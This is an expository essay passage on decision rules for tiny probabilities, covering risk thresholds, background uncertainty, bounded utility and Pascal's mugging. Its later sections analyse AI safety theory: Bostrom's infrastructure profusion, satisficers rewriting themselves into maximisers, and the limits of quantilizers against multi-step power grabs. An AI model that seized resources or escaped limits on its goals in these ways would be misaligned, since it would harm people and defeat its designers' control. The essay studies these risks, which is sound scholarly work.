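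Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, explains how each step can look right when the conclusion is wrong. On one theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose there are 200 acceptable places for the threshold, one at each trade from the 1,301st to the 1,500th. Some trade crosses the threshold wherever we put it, so the statement "some trade crosses the threshold" is true. But for any one of these 200 trades, "this trade does not cross the threshold" holds for 199 of the 200 places, which makes it nearly true. A conclusion drawn from a few nearly true premises is also nearly true, but one drawn from 200 of them can be plainly false.

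This explains well why nobody can point to the bad trade, but it is less useful to an agent that has to accept or refuse the 1,301st. If the agent accepts every trade that is nearly certain not to cross the threshold, it accepts all 200. Thomas mentions a view on which an agent should act, with high probability, as if a nearly true claim were true. If the agent follows this view by refusing each trade with a probability of 1 in 200, it still has a 37% chance of accepting them all. It could stop once it has passed half the acceptable thresholds, or pick one threshold and keep to it, but then it behaves exactly like an agent with a sharp threshold. At the 1,400th trade, for example, it turns down any number of years to avoid a drop in probability of less than one in a hundred million.

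Faster computation won't settle where to stop rounding off differences, because what counts as negligible is vague even when the agent's estimates are precise. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* presents Adam Elga's challenge to anyone who allows imprecise probabilities, which is to explain how they should guide action. Defenders of a vague threshold must likewise explain how that threshold should guide action.

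One answer is to choose a stopping point in advance. Quinn argued that the self-torturer should do this, and that a reasonable plan still binds him later if it correctly foresaw how his preferences would change. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, appeal instead to projects with no definite point of completion, which they think require changes to the standard theory of rational choice. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that they do not if the puzzle is just another sorites. A plan does get the agent to stop, and vagueness makes the exact stopping point easier to defend, since many others would have been as good. But the agent still has to refuse the next trade, whatever its payoff.

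Barrett admits that vagueness gives no protection to an agent that evaluates only the difference each act makes. Suppose such an agent treats a 5% chance as negligible and has $1,000,000 for certain. It will pay a small fee for a trade that adds $50 and lowers its chance of the million to 95%, because it ignores the lost 5%. Judging the next trade from its new position, it pays again for another $50 and a 90% chance. If it is then offered a trade back to the certain million, it pays a third fee, because a ten-point gain is too large to ignore. It now has what it started with, minus three fees. The same thing happens with the long series of trades, because the agent judges each trade from its current position and never counts its earlier losses.

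Barrett replies that fanatics can lose any finite amount by swapping St. Petersburg tickets. These losses are larger than those of an agent that rounds off small differences, but they require a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, while three ordinary tickets are enough to exploit the agent that rounds.

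## Many choices and a large, uncertain world

An agent that ignores tiny risks can ruin itself even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose it ignores every chance below 1 in 100,000, and it can earn a dollar by pressing a button that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing it. It presses. If it gets the same offer 50,000 times and the risks are independent, the chance that it dies along the way is

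$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{50{,}000}\approx 4.9\%.$$

If it gets the offer ten million times, its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 22,000. An agent that makes one choice a second would make ten million in under four months.

An agent that maximizes expected utility makes the same decision however it groups the offers, provided that their utilities are additive. If it values its life at $5 million, each press costs $5 in expectation and earns $1, so it refuses both the first press and the whole series for the same reason. An agent that uses a risk threshold can accept each press but reject the series, because the risk of each press stays below the threshold while the total risk grows past it.

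Drivers are in this position. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* repeats an estimate that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. The risk on a ten-mile drive is then 1 in 50 million. Buffon would ignore a risk that small, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Over 600,000 miles, a plausible total for fifty years, the risk is about 1 in 830, which Buffon would take into account.

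In 2016 Yoaav Isaacs objected that discounting small probabilities permits arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. This is clearest when the risks are mutually exclusive. Suppose a machine will draw one number from one to a million. An agent gets a cent for each number it accepts, but dies if the machine draws a number it accepted. Each number adds a one-in-a-million chance of death. An agent that discounts risks this small and considers each number separately will accept them all, so it will receive $10,000 and be certain to die.

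Kosonen summarises a reply to such cases from Nick Smith and Monton. They hold that a person who faces several relevantly similar choices must judge them together, and should not ignore a risk if its total probability is above the threshold. Under this rule, the agent refuses the bargain with the machine and the driver wears a seat belt, at least at first. Suppose a driver with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 has a hundred long drives ahead, each with a one-in-a-million risk. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, so the driver wears the belt. With ten drives left, the total has fallen just below the threshold, and a driver who counts only the remaining drives will take the belt off. Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton assume rational agents can commit themselves to future choices. A driver who has made such a commitment wears the belt to the end, although by then the rule no longer gives any reason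 to.

The agent has to decide which choices are similar enough to count together. If it puts all risks of death in one group, the total is far above any threshold, and it can never ignore a risk of death. It can ignore the risk on nearly every road if each road is a separate group. The more finely an agent describes its choices, the fewer of them look alike, so dividing up choices raises the same problem as dividing up outcomes.

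### A threshold for a lifetime

Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, proposed making the number of choices part of the threshold. The idea comes from the long-run argument for expected utility, which assumes enough repetitions. Suppose someone offers to create $10^{100}$ happy lives, and the chance that they can and will is $10^{-21}$. An agent that took one such deal every second for sixty years would make about 1.9 billion of them, and the probability that none would ever pay off is still 0.999999999998. Sotala concluded that the expected value is no guide to what the agent would get. The agent should therefore ignore a probability $p$ whenever

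$$N\times p<1,$$

where $N$ is the number of deals with that probability it can make in its life.

Sotala's example has three actions and a life of 1,000 units of time:

| Action | Time | Chance of paying off | Expected utility each time | Expected payoffs in a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | astronomical | 0.000000000003 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 |

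The agent ignores B. Always choosing A is worth 2,000 over a lifetime and always choosing C is worth 4,000, so it chooses C.

The answer depends on how long the agent lives. An agent with only 400 units could take C 80 times and expect 0.8 payoffs, so it would ignore C and settle for A. An agent with 300 trillion units could expect B to pay off once, so it would choose only B for the rest of its life. The rule protects short-lived agents from the mugger much better than long-lived ones.

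Sotala admitted that a cut-off of one expected event is too high, since most people will never have a serious crash and so wouldn't bother with seat belts under that rule. An agent could lower the cut-off to 0.001 expected events, but Sotala had no principled way to choose the number. A commenter pointed out that someone who expects to live exactly 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years and devote their whole life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Another answered that nobody knows how long they will live, so their concern should fade gradually.

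It is also unclear whose lifetime counts, and the threshold falls as the rule covers more people or more time. A gamble that will almost certainly fail for one person may still be a good strategy for their genes, because many people carry the same genes and one of them might succeed. Sotala asked whether the rule should apply to a person or to the whole species, and a commenter suggested using the remaining usable lifespan of the universe.

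### Risks that each person can ignore

A comment on the same post proposes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets. Each ticket holder gets a dollar, except for one chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will take a ticket as free money. The organiser pays out $9,999 and collects $20,000. Each ticket holder makes only one choice, so judging one person's choices together does not help.

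In a higher-stakes case described by Kosonen, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to use. Suppose there are ten million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. If every operator fires, the asteroid is almost certain to miss. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, they consider only the cost, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Derek Parfit called such cases *Each-We Dilemmas*, in which each person does better by a theory's own standard but the group does worse by it. Barrington notes that Allen Buchanan used similar reasoning against the Marxist prediction that workers will revolt, since a revolution might benefit every worker greatly but each has only a negligible chance of making it succeed.

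A group can also disagree with all its members about whether to ignore a risk. Suppose a new factory would be worth $5 to each of ten million residents and would expose each to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Residents who ignore the risk all want the factory. A council considering the whole population expects ten deaths, which it could not ignore under any reasonable threshold for discounting small probabilities. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen uses cases like this to reject *Ex Ante Pareto*, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone.

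As a remedy, Kosonen considers *Collective Difference-Making*, which tells agents to take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Agents could do this by lowering their thresholds until the dilemmas disappear, or by judging everyone's choices together as if one person faced them all. For example, a charitable donor might ignore the effect of their own gift but not the combined effect of all the gifts. On the estimates Kosonen uses, $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, while $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000.

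But Kosonen asks whether the group includes children, animals, aliens or AI systems. Evidential decision theory offers an answer, because it ranks an act by the results the agent should expect *given* that it performs the act. If a million copies of one agent each get a single offer to press the dollar button, and one copy presses it, the others almost certainly do too. The chance that at least one of them dies is then 63%, so each copy should refuse if it cares about the others. This reasoning gets weaker as the agents become less alike, so it may not persuade ten million strangers to fire at an asteroid.

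Adding agents does not make the mugger's offer any better. Kosonen notes that if a googolplex of people all met the same mugger and paid, the chance that any of them would get the reward would still be tiny, because every payout depends on whether he has magical powers. The operators' chances of success are independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds grows with their number. Judging choices collectively can therefore support seat belts and asteroid defence while still rejecting the mugger's offer, which most of the repairs in earlier sections could not do.

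The drawback is that what an agent should do depends on what agents elsewhere are facing. Suppose many distant planets each have their own asteroid and one weak defence system. If the inhabitants of each planet dismiss their own chance of success, all the planets are lost. To avoid this, they would have to count the other planets too. Kosonen writes that with enough agents to count, one might rarely discount anything. Nobody knows how many agents there are, and an agent may think there is a tiny chance that countless others face similar choices. Ignoring that chance and taking it seriously are both self-supporting policies. If the agent ignores it, it will treat the group as small and may go on ignoring tiny chances. If the agent takes it seriously, it will treat the group as huge and should take tiny chances seriously.

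In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, considering the larger series to which each decision belongs, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for gambles that are likely to pay off occasionally over the series, but it does not cover Satan's coin, which will almost certainly never land heads in 20 million flips.

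### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Even an agent that makes only one choice may have to follow expected value if it is uncertain enough about everything the choice does not affect. This is the main result of *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019). It relies on stochastic dominance, a much weaker principle than maximising expected utility and one that even people who dislike long shots tend to accept.

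Tarsney separates an option's *simple payoff*, which is what the option itself yields, from the *background payoff*, which the agent will get whatever it chooses. Someone picking a retirement fund cares about their total wealth at 65, which is the value of the fund plus everything else they will own. For an agent that cares about the total value in the world, the background includes every life it has no influence on, and its uncertainty about that total is enormous. The background must be independent of the choice and of the simple payoff. If its probability density is $\beta$, and an option yields $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the density of the total is

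$$p_1\,\beta(x-v_1)+p_2\,\beta(x-v_2)+\dots$$

Each possible payoff shifts the background curve sideways, and the option's own curve is the weighted average of the shifted ones.

Take the two charities from the first section. Charity A saves one person for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. By themselves, neither dominates the other, because A is certain to save at least one person and only B can save more. Now add a background measured in lives. Suppose its density is highest at some middle value and falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every 1,000 lives in either direction. The chances of reaching three different totals are then:

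| Total of at least | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 below the middle | 99.663% | 99.665% |
| The middle | 50.05% | 50.32% |
| 5,000 above the middle | 0.337% | 0.343% |

B has the better chance at every level, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must now choose B, however much they dislike risk.

To see why, compare the chances that B and A have of taking the total above some level $x$. B's chance minus A's is

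$$\int \big[P(v_B>t)-P(v_A>t)\big]\,\beta(x-t)\,dt.$$

If $\beta$ were flat, this would be the difference in expected value multiplied by a constant, so the option with the higher expected value would win at every level. No density is flat everywhere, but a wide background is nearly flat across the 1,000 lives at stake here.

The tails also have to fall slowly enough. In the integral, B has an advantage of 0.01 across a range of 999 lives, which comes to 9.99, and A has an advantage of 0.99 across a range of one life. B therefore dominates if $\beta$ never changes by more than a factor of ten across any range of 1,000 lives. In the example, it changes by a factor of 2.7 at most. A normal distribution can't meet the condition, however wide it is, because it falls by ever larger factors further out. If its standard deviation is 1,000 lives, A gives the better chance of avoiding a total more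 than about ten standard deviations below the mean. Such a total has a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{23}$, but A's advantage there is enough to prevent dominance. So whether an agent has to choose B can depend on the part of the curve for which it has the least evidence.

Tarsney also proves that dominance is harder to achieve when the higher expected value comes from smaller probabilities of more extreme payoffs. Suppose the background density falls by a factor of $e$ for every $s$ lives, and a gamble offers a chance $p$ of saving $V$ lives. For the gamble to beat one life for certain in the lower tail, it needs

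$$p\,(1-e^{-V/s})\ge 1-e^{-1/s}.$$

The left side is at most $p$, however large $V$ is, and the right side is about $1/s$. The inequality can therefore hold only if $s$ is at least about $1/p$. If $s$ is ten billion lives, the agent may turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of people. This limit comes from the agent's own uncertainty, so nobody has to choose it as they would an ordinary discounting threshold.

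But it does not always exclude Bostrom's mugger. Pascal has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of the reward and a wallet worth one happy day, so with a background of this shape, paying dominates once the scale of his uncertainty passes 10 quadrillion days, or about 340 billion lives of eighty years. Pascal may keep the wallet if he cares only about his own happiness, because his uncertainty is then nowhere near that large. If he cares equally about everyone who will ever live, it may well be larger, in which case he has to pay.

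An agent can avoid this result by evaluating only the difference its act makes, which removes the background, but as explained earlier this gives up stochastic dominance. It can also do so by learning more. If Charity A's donor learned enough about the rest of the world to reduce the scale of their uncertainty from 1,000 lives to 50, B would no longer dominate and the donor could choose the sure thing again.

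### Small differences between ordinary probabilities

When we account for the rest of the world, many choices that seemed to involve tiny probabilities turn out not to. Voting was an example in the first section, and *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) adds donating to reduce the risk of human extinction. Survival and extinction both have substantial probabilities whatever one donor does, and a donation can only shift them slightly.

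A threshold may do nothing in such cases. Suppose a coin is very slightly biased, with a 0.499999 chance of heads and a 0.500001 chance of tails:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The safe option adds one unit to whatever happens, and the long shot raises the chance of the million by two in a million. Expected value favours the long shot by one unit. Someone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure unit for a two-in-a-million chance of a million will probably object to the long shot here too, but there is no improbable state or outcome to ignore. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 cuts a little off each end of both prospects and still ranks the long shot higher. Only an agent that rounds off small *differences* would treat the two chances of the million as equal and take the unit.

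Tarsney argues that no agent should always reject long shots in this wider sense. Such an agent might, for example, always prefer a sure unit to an extra one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful outcome, no matter how wonderful. Suppose it starts with that outcome for certain and can trade a one-in-a-million chance of it for one unit, a million times. It prefers to make every trade, and ends up with a million units and no chance of the wonderful outcome. But if that outcome was worth a billion units, the agent must prefer what it had at the start, so its preferences are circular. The argument assumes only that preferences should not be circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome can be made better or worse.

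Since fanaticism has serious problems too, Tarsney suggests *permissivism*, the view that rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor their opposite. An agent might then have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot, and could reasonably choose either. By 2026 Tarsney had developed this view further, holding that agents may be anywhere from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical, and that only the most sweeping versions of either attitude are irrational.

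In practice, agents who reject fanaticism have less freedom to refuse long shots than it seems. Tarsney considers people deciding how to do the most good, such as a graduate who could join the diplomatic service in the hope of making nuclear war slightly less likely, or choose a career with more certain benefits. Small effects on the probability of extreme outcomes may well determine which option has the higher expected value, so someone who maximises expected value should often take the long shot. Tarsney argues that agents who reject fanaticism will often, though not always, have to make the same choice, because we are so uncertain about the rest of the world. They can still refuse when the probability is small even compared with that uncertainty.

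## Limits on value and goals that are good enough

The main alternative to ignoring small probabilities is bounded utility, which puts a finite ceiling and floor on how much any outcome can be worth. The agent keeps its exact probabilities and still picks the option with the highest expected utility.

### A ceiling on value

Suppose Pascal's utility for $x$ extra happy days is

$$u(x)=1-e^{-x/k}.$$

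At first his utility rises almost in proportion to the days, then it levels off, and it never quite reaches 1. The constant $k$ determines how soon it levels off. If $k$ is 30,000 days, or about 82 years, the first 30,000 days bring his utility to 0.63 and the next 30,000 bring it to 0.86.

Bostrom's mugger offers $X$ days with probability $p$, in return for a wallet worth $c$ days. Paying is worthwhile only if

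$$p\,(1-e^{-X/k})>1-e^{-c/k}.$$

The bracket on the left never exceeds 1, and the right side is about $c/k$. If the wallet is worth one day, Pascal should therefore refuse any offer with a chance below about 1 in 30,000, however much the mugger promises. Kosonen points out that the offer still has some value, because it gives a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling. At a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer is worth about a quarter of a microsecond of happiness.

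This formula caps only the utility of gains. For negative $x$, utility falls without limit and faster than $x$ does, so Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens harm, would have more power over Pascal than before. Pascal also needs a lower bound, which he can get by setting $u(-x)=-u(x)$ for positive $x$.

More precise calculation has little effect on such an agent. Splitting an outcome into finer ones changes nothing if they are equally good, and very little if they are nearly so. Correcting the thirtieth decimal place of a probability changes the expected utility by about $10^{-30}$ at most, though the same correction might reverse the choice of a discounter with a sharp threshold. New hypotheses also have little effect if they are improbable. If Pascal has left out hypotheses with a total probability of one in a billion, they can change the expected utility of an act by at most a billionth, which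 is worth 2.6 seconds of happiness to him. If utility were unbounded, the next hypothesis could always outweigh all the earlier ones.

A ceiling and floor on value limit the stakes, so they also make the other rules of thumb acceptable approximations again. Pascal can ignore the mugger, or assume that the mugger's remote rewards and punishments cancel out, and lose almost nothing.

Bounded utility is also the orthodox view, because the Continuity axiom requires it. Kosonen explains that if utility had no upper bound, someone could construct a St. Petersburg ticket with infinite expected utility. The ticket is better than a good dinner, which is better than a cold supper. Continuity then requires that some gamble that yields either the ticket or the supper be worse than the dinner. But any gamble with a chance of the ticket, however small, has infinite expected utility, so none is worse than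 the dinner.

### What the ceiling costs

Pascal's caution about muggers extends to offers that are almost certain to succeed. With $k$ at 30,000 days, a guaranteed 300,000 days (about 820 years) takes him 99.995% of the way to the ceiling. He therefore prefers it to a 99.99% chance of any longer life, even one of a trillion years.

Beckstead and Thomas give a case in which no probability is small. One gamble on a fair coin gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gives $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close enough to the upper limit on value, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery counts for more than the additional happy years. A lower limit has stranger effects. In Kosonen's example, heads creates a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives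 one person a lollipop. Near the lower limit, adding a second lollipop on tails can improve the gamble even if a great many more unhappy lives are added on heads.

How bad this is depends on what the ceiling applies to. Someone might well feel that their own ten-billionth year would add little. It is much harder to believe that a stranger's suffering matters less because many others are already suffering, which is why Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor on value.

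The level of the ceiling also looks arbitrary. A commenter on *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected that if the bounds are wide enough, Pascal's mugging works as well as ever. The formula shows how wide they have to be:

| $k$ | Lowest chance worth a happy day | Value to Pascal of Bostrom's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 82 years | 1 in 30,000 | 0.26 microseconds |
| 2.7 billion years | 1 in a trillion | 9 seconds |
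| 27 trillion years | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 day |
| 270 trillion years | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 10 days |

With these figures, Pascal can comfortably keep his wallet, but $k$ also determines which large gains he passes up. Suppose a charity measures value in lives saved and doesn't want to give up saving one life for certain in exchange for less than a one-in-a-billion chance of anything. It needs a $k$ of about a billion lives. But saving eight billion people would then take it 99.97% of the way to its ceiling, so it would rather do that for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. A higher ceiling would make this preference less extreme, but the charity would also accept more long shots.

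Kosonen's main objection concerns people who think that total well-being determines how good an outcome is, but who put a ceiling on the utility of that total. Suppose the total is $W$ and its utility is $1-e^{-W/100}$. If a coin lands heads, many other people will have excellent lives with a total well-being of 1,000. If it lands tails, their lives will be neutral and count for nothing. The choice affects only Alice:

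| | Heads: others have 1,000 | Tails: others have 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Alice has 10 | Alice has 10 |
| Risky | Alice has 30 | Alice has 9 |

Risky is clearly better for Alice, who has an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 1, and it makes no difference to anyone else. It is still better for her if her own utility levels off according to the same formula. But on heads the world's utility is already close to its ceiling, so her gain of 20 adds only 0.000007, while on tails her loss of 1 subtracts 0.009. The agent therefore chooses Safe, although it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

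Every curve with a ceiling has this problem. If each equal gain in well-being counted for at least as much as the one before, a thousand gains would be worth at least a thousand times the first, and enough of them would pass any ceiling. So at some point a gain must count for less because other people are doing well, and a case like Alice's follows. This objection is not a reason to ignore small probabilities instead, since Kosonen grants that doing so also violates Ex Ante Pareto, as the factory example showed.

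### Long shots that a ceiling lets through

Even a low ceiling on value does not rule out every low-probability bet. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past generations lived equally well, but cannot exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The utopians can choose an action that modestly benefits everyone alive if the accepted history is true, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. Suppose the world's value is $20k$ on the accepted history and zero on the conspiracy theory, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A benefit of $k/10$ on the accepted history then adds $2\times10^{-10}$ to expected utility. A benefit of $k/1000$ on the conspiracy theory adds $10^{-9}$, five times as much, so the utopians should bet on the conspiracy theory.

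A mugger can use the same trick without promising anything astronomical. Suppose Pascal has already enjoyed 600,000 happy days, which is $20k$, and his utility depends on his whole life. A stranger tells him that these memories are false, that he has hardly lived at all, and that he can have the 600,000 days in return for his wallet. If this is true, nearly the whole range of utility is at stake. If it is false, Pascal is so close to the ceiling that a day is worth only $7\times10^{-14}$. He should therefore pay if the story has a chance of more than about one in 15 trillion, although with the same ceiling he would once have refused anything below 1 in 30,000.

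Pascal can avoid this problem by counting only the days still to come. With this formula, that changes none of his other choices as long as he is sure of his past, because a fixed number of past days scales all his future utilities by the same factor. The utopians cannot avoid the problem as easily if they care about everyone who ever lived. Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty also still applies when utility has a ceiling, because any agent that gives a higher utility to a larger total obeys stochastic dominance.

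### The goal that is never finished

A goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve is a simple case of bounded utility. The utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent gains nothing by overshooting. It seems that an AI with such a goal should do the job and stop.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a limited goal might not stop a superintelligent AI from continuing to act. Suppose someone tells the AI to make exactly one million paperclips, and it makes them. It still can't be certain that it succeeded, because it might have hallucinated the paperclips or have false memories of making them. As long as it gives failure some probability, it can improve its expected utility by checking again.

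Suppose that after one careful count, the AI estimates a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and each further check, with any repairs, cuts that chance by 90%. The checks have no downside for the AI.

| Further checks | Chance of failure | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-6}$ | $9\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10 | $10^{-16}$ | $9\times10^{-17}$ |
| 100 | $10^{-106}$ | $9\times10^{-107}$ |

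The AI gains nothing by stopping, so it always does better to check. It also does better to build better cameras, more computers to analyse the pictures, and defences against anyone who might steal a paperclip. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes it as an AI turning most resources into infrastructure at our expense, and notes that even a goal of ten paperclips could lead to it.

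Imprecise arithmetic would stop the AI's checking by accident. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that stored the chance of *success* would round it to exactly 1 after 11 further checks and stop. A program that stored the chance of *failure* would continue for more than 300, because it could represent far smaller numbers. With exact arithmetic it would never stop. Capping the value of paperclips protects the AI from muggers, but a gain of $10^{-107}$ is still greater than zero.

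The obvious reply is to count the effort of searching against the AI's utility. A commenter on David Althaus's *In Praise of Maximizing* (2015) remarked that the problem to be optimised can include this effort. If each check reduces utility by a billionth of a unit, the AI makes three more checks and stops, even with more exact arithmetic, because a fourth would gain less than that.

Reducing the penalty for each check leads to more checks. If a stronger agent can check with a penalty of only $10^{-30}$ of a unit, it makes 24 checks. The penalty also has to cover the things people want the AI to leave alone. If it counts only the AI's own computing time, then building a separate machine to do the checking could carry little penalty. To set the penalty properly, the designers would have to assign a value to almost everything the AI might use or damage, which a simple goal like making a million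 paperclips was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Accepting what is good enough

Someone could instead tell the AI to stop once success is probable enough. A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a target. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is 9 and it doesn't need to count them again.

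This sounds much like a ceiling on utility, but the limit is in a different place. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared

$$\min(E[\text{paperclips}],\,9)\quad\text{and}\quad E[\min(\text{paperclips},\,9)].$$

Consider a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips. The satisficer on the left limits only the expectation, which here is ten paperclips, so it regards the gamble as good enough. This limit allows it to stop but leaves it open to muggers who offer such gambles. The agent on the right caps each outcome at nine paperclips before averaging, so it values the gamble at $9\times10^{-100}$ and would much rather make nine paperclips. The cap protects it from muggers but doesn't allow it to stop, because it can always gain a little by checking that there really are nine.

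Armstrong's own worry was about satisficers that can rewrite themselves. For any utility function $U$,

$$E[U\mid\text{an agent maximises }U]\ \ge\ E[U\mid\text{an agent satisfices }U],$$

unless others punish the agent for being a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes settles for less. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its target, it has another acceptable option, which is to turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work out what to do. For a self-improving agent this may be the easier of the two. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their programming very carefully rules this out.

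The title overstates the argument. Several commenters replied that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. But another, BruceyB, found a case in which becoming a maximiser is the only option that is good enough. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. She knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected result is 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and so expect 9 overall, which means Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

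She would not have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy at the start and keep to it, but the strategy she needs is the maximiser's. Another commenter suggested building satisfaction into the utility function, for example by assigning a utility of 1 to any expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11 and 0 to anything else. Such an agent would refuse to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser. Armstrong answered that it is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. A satisficer that never changes its own code could also build a maximising assistant, which might keep maximising after the satisficer was satisfied.

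### Quantilizers

A satisficer's rule does not specify which acceptable option to take, and some of those options are terrible in ways the utility function does not measure. Jessica Taylor proposed a more definite rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the rule. An agent that follows it, which Taylor called a *quantilizer*, starts with a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and then chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.

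With $q=0.1$, the agent picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. It cannot make any action more than ten times as likely as it was, because at most it moves all the probability into that tenth. In general, if $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c$ is any cost that is never negative,

$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_Q[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of imitating a person, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The main advantage over penalizing the agent for effort is that nobody has to specify the harm. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

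The bound holds however precisely the agent calculates. Suppose one person in a billion, after finishing a batch of paperclips, would take over the nearest power station to run more checks. A maximiser does this even if the gain is only $10^{-107}$. A 0.1-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 100 million, even if it ranks the plan first, because it uses expected utilities only to rank actions. If one person in a thousand would give the mugger a wallet, the quantilizer does so at most one time in a hundred, whatever the mugger promises.

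This also answers much of Armstrong's worry. As MIRI puts it, maximising can be a good way to satisfice but is "not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". A quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if people would rarely do so.

The usefulness of the bound then depends on the base distribution. A distribution based on human behaviour gives the same total probability to taking over power stations whether the agent lists this as one action or as a thousand, but under a uniform distribution over listed actions, the probability rises with the number of entries. If the list has one entry for stopping and 999 for different ways of acquiring more machines, the uniform base already gives acquisition a probability of 99.9%, and the bound is worthless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision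 rules it examines for power-seeking.

A quantilizer can also fail with a good base. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games. Repetition weakens the bound because the increases in probability multiply. Suppose a dangerous plan takes 20 steps, and at each step a person would choose the necessary action one time in ten. The person would complete the plan once in $10^{20}$ attempts. But if the necessary action always ranks in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time completes it every time. Each choice makes the necessary action only ten times more likely, but the 20 choices together make the plan $10^{20}$ times more likely. To keep the factor at ten overall, the agent has to draw a complete 20-step policy at the start and then follow it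 without choosing again.

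## Whether the rule is still endorsed after learning more

A stronger agent can often find out more before it chooses, and it can sometimes predict what it would choose once it knew. The first section described Negative Reflection, the principle that if A is not better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A is not better than B now. Russell pairs it with Positive Reflection, the principle that if A is at least as good as B whatever the answer, then A is at least as good as B now. Both principles rule out preferring B today if you would prefer A whatever you learned.

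An agent that ignores small probabilities can fail this test over a single coin toss. Suppose its threshold is one in a million, and someone offers it a bet on a coin that has landed but is still covered. If the coin shows tails, the agent wins $1. If it shows heads, the agent pays $100 for a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars. If the agent sees heads before deciding, it counts the prize, because the chance is above its threshold, and values the ticket at $1,500. If it sees tails, it knows it will gain $1. So it would accept the bet after seeing either result. But while the coin is covered, the chance of winning the billion is only 0.75 in a million, so the agent ignores the prize, expects to lose $49.50, and refuses. Agents using Kosonen's cumulative versions of the rule, which handled finer descriptions well, also refuse the bet beforehand and accept it after either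 result.

The agent would even pay $49 to keep the coin covered, since it can foresee that it will take the bet if it looks. Likewise, if the bet depended on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, the agent would pay to avoid calculating that digit.

### The value of free information

An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid information in a case like this. Russell and Isaacs cite I. J. Good's theorem from the 1960s, which shows that free information never lowers such an agent's expected utility.

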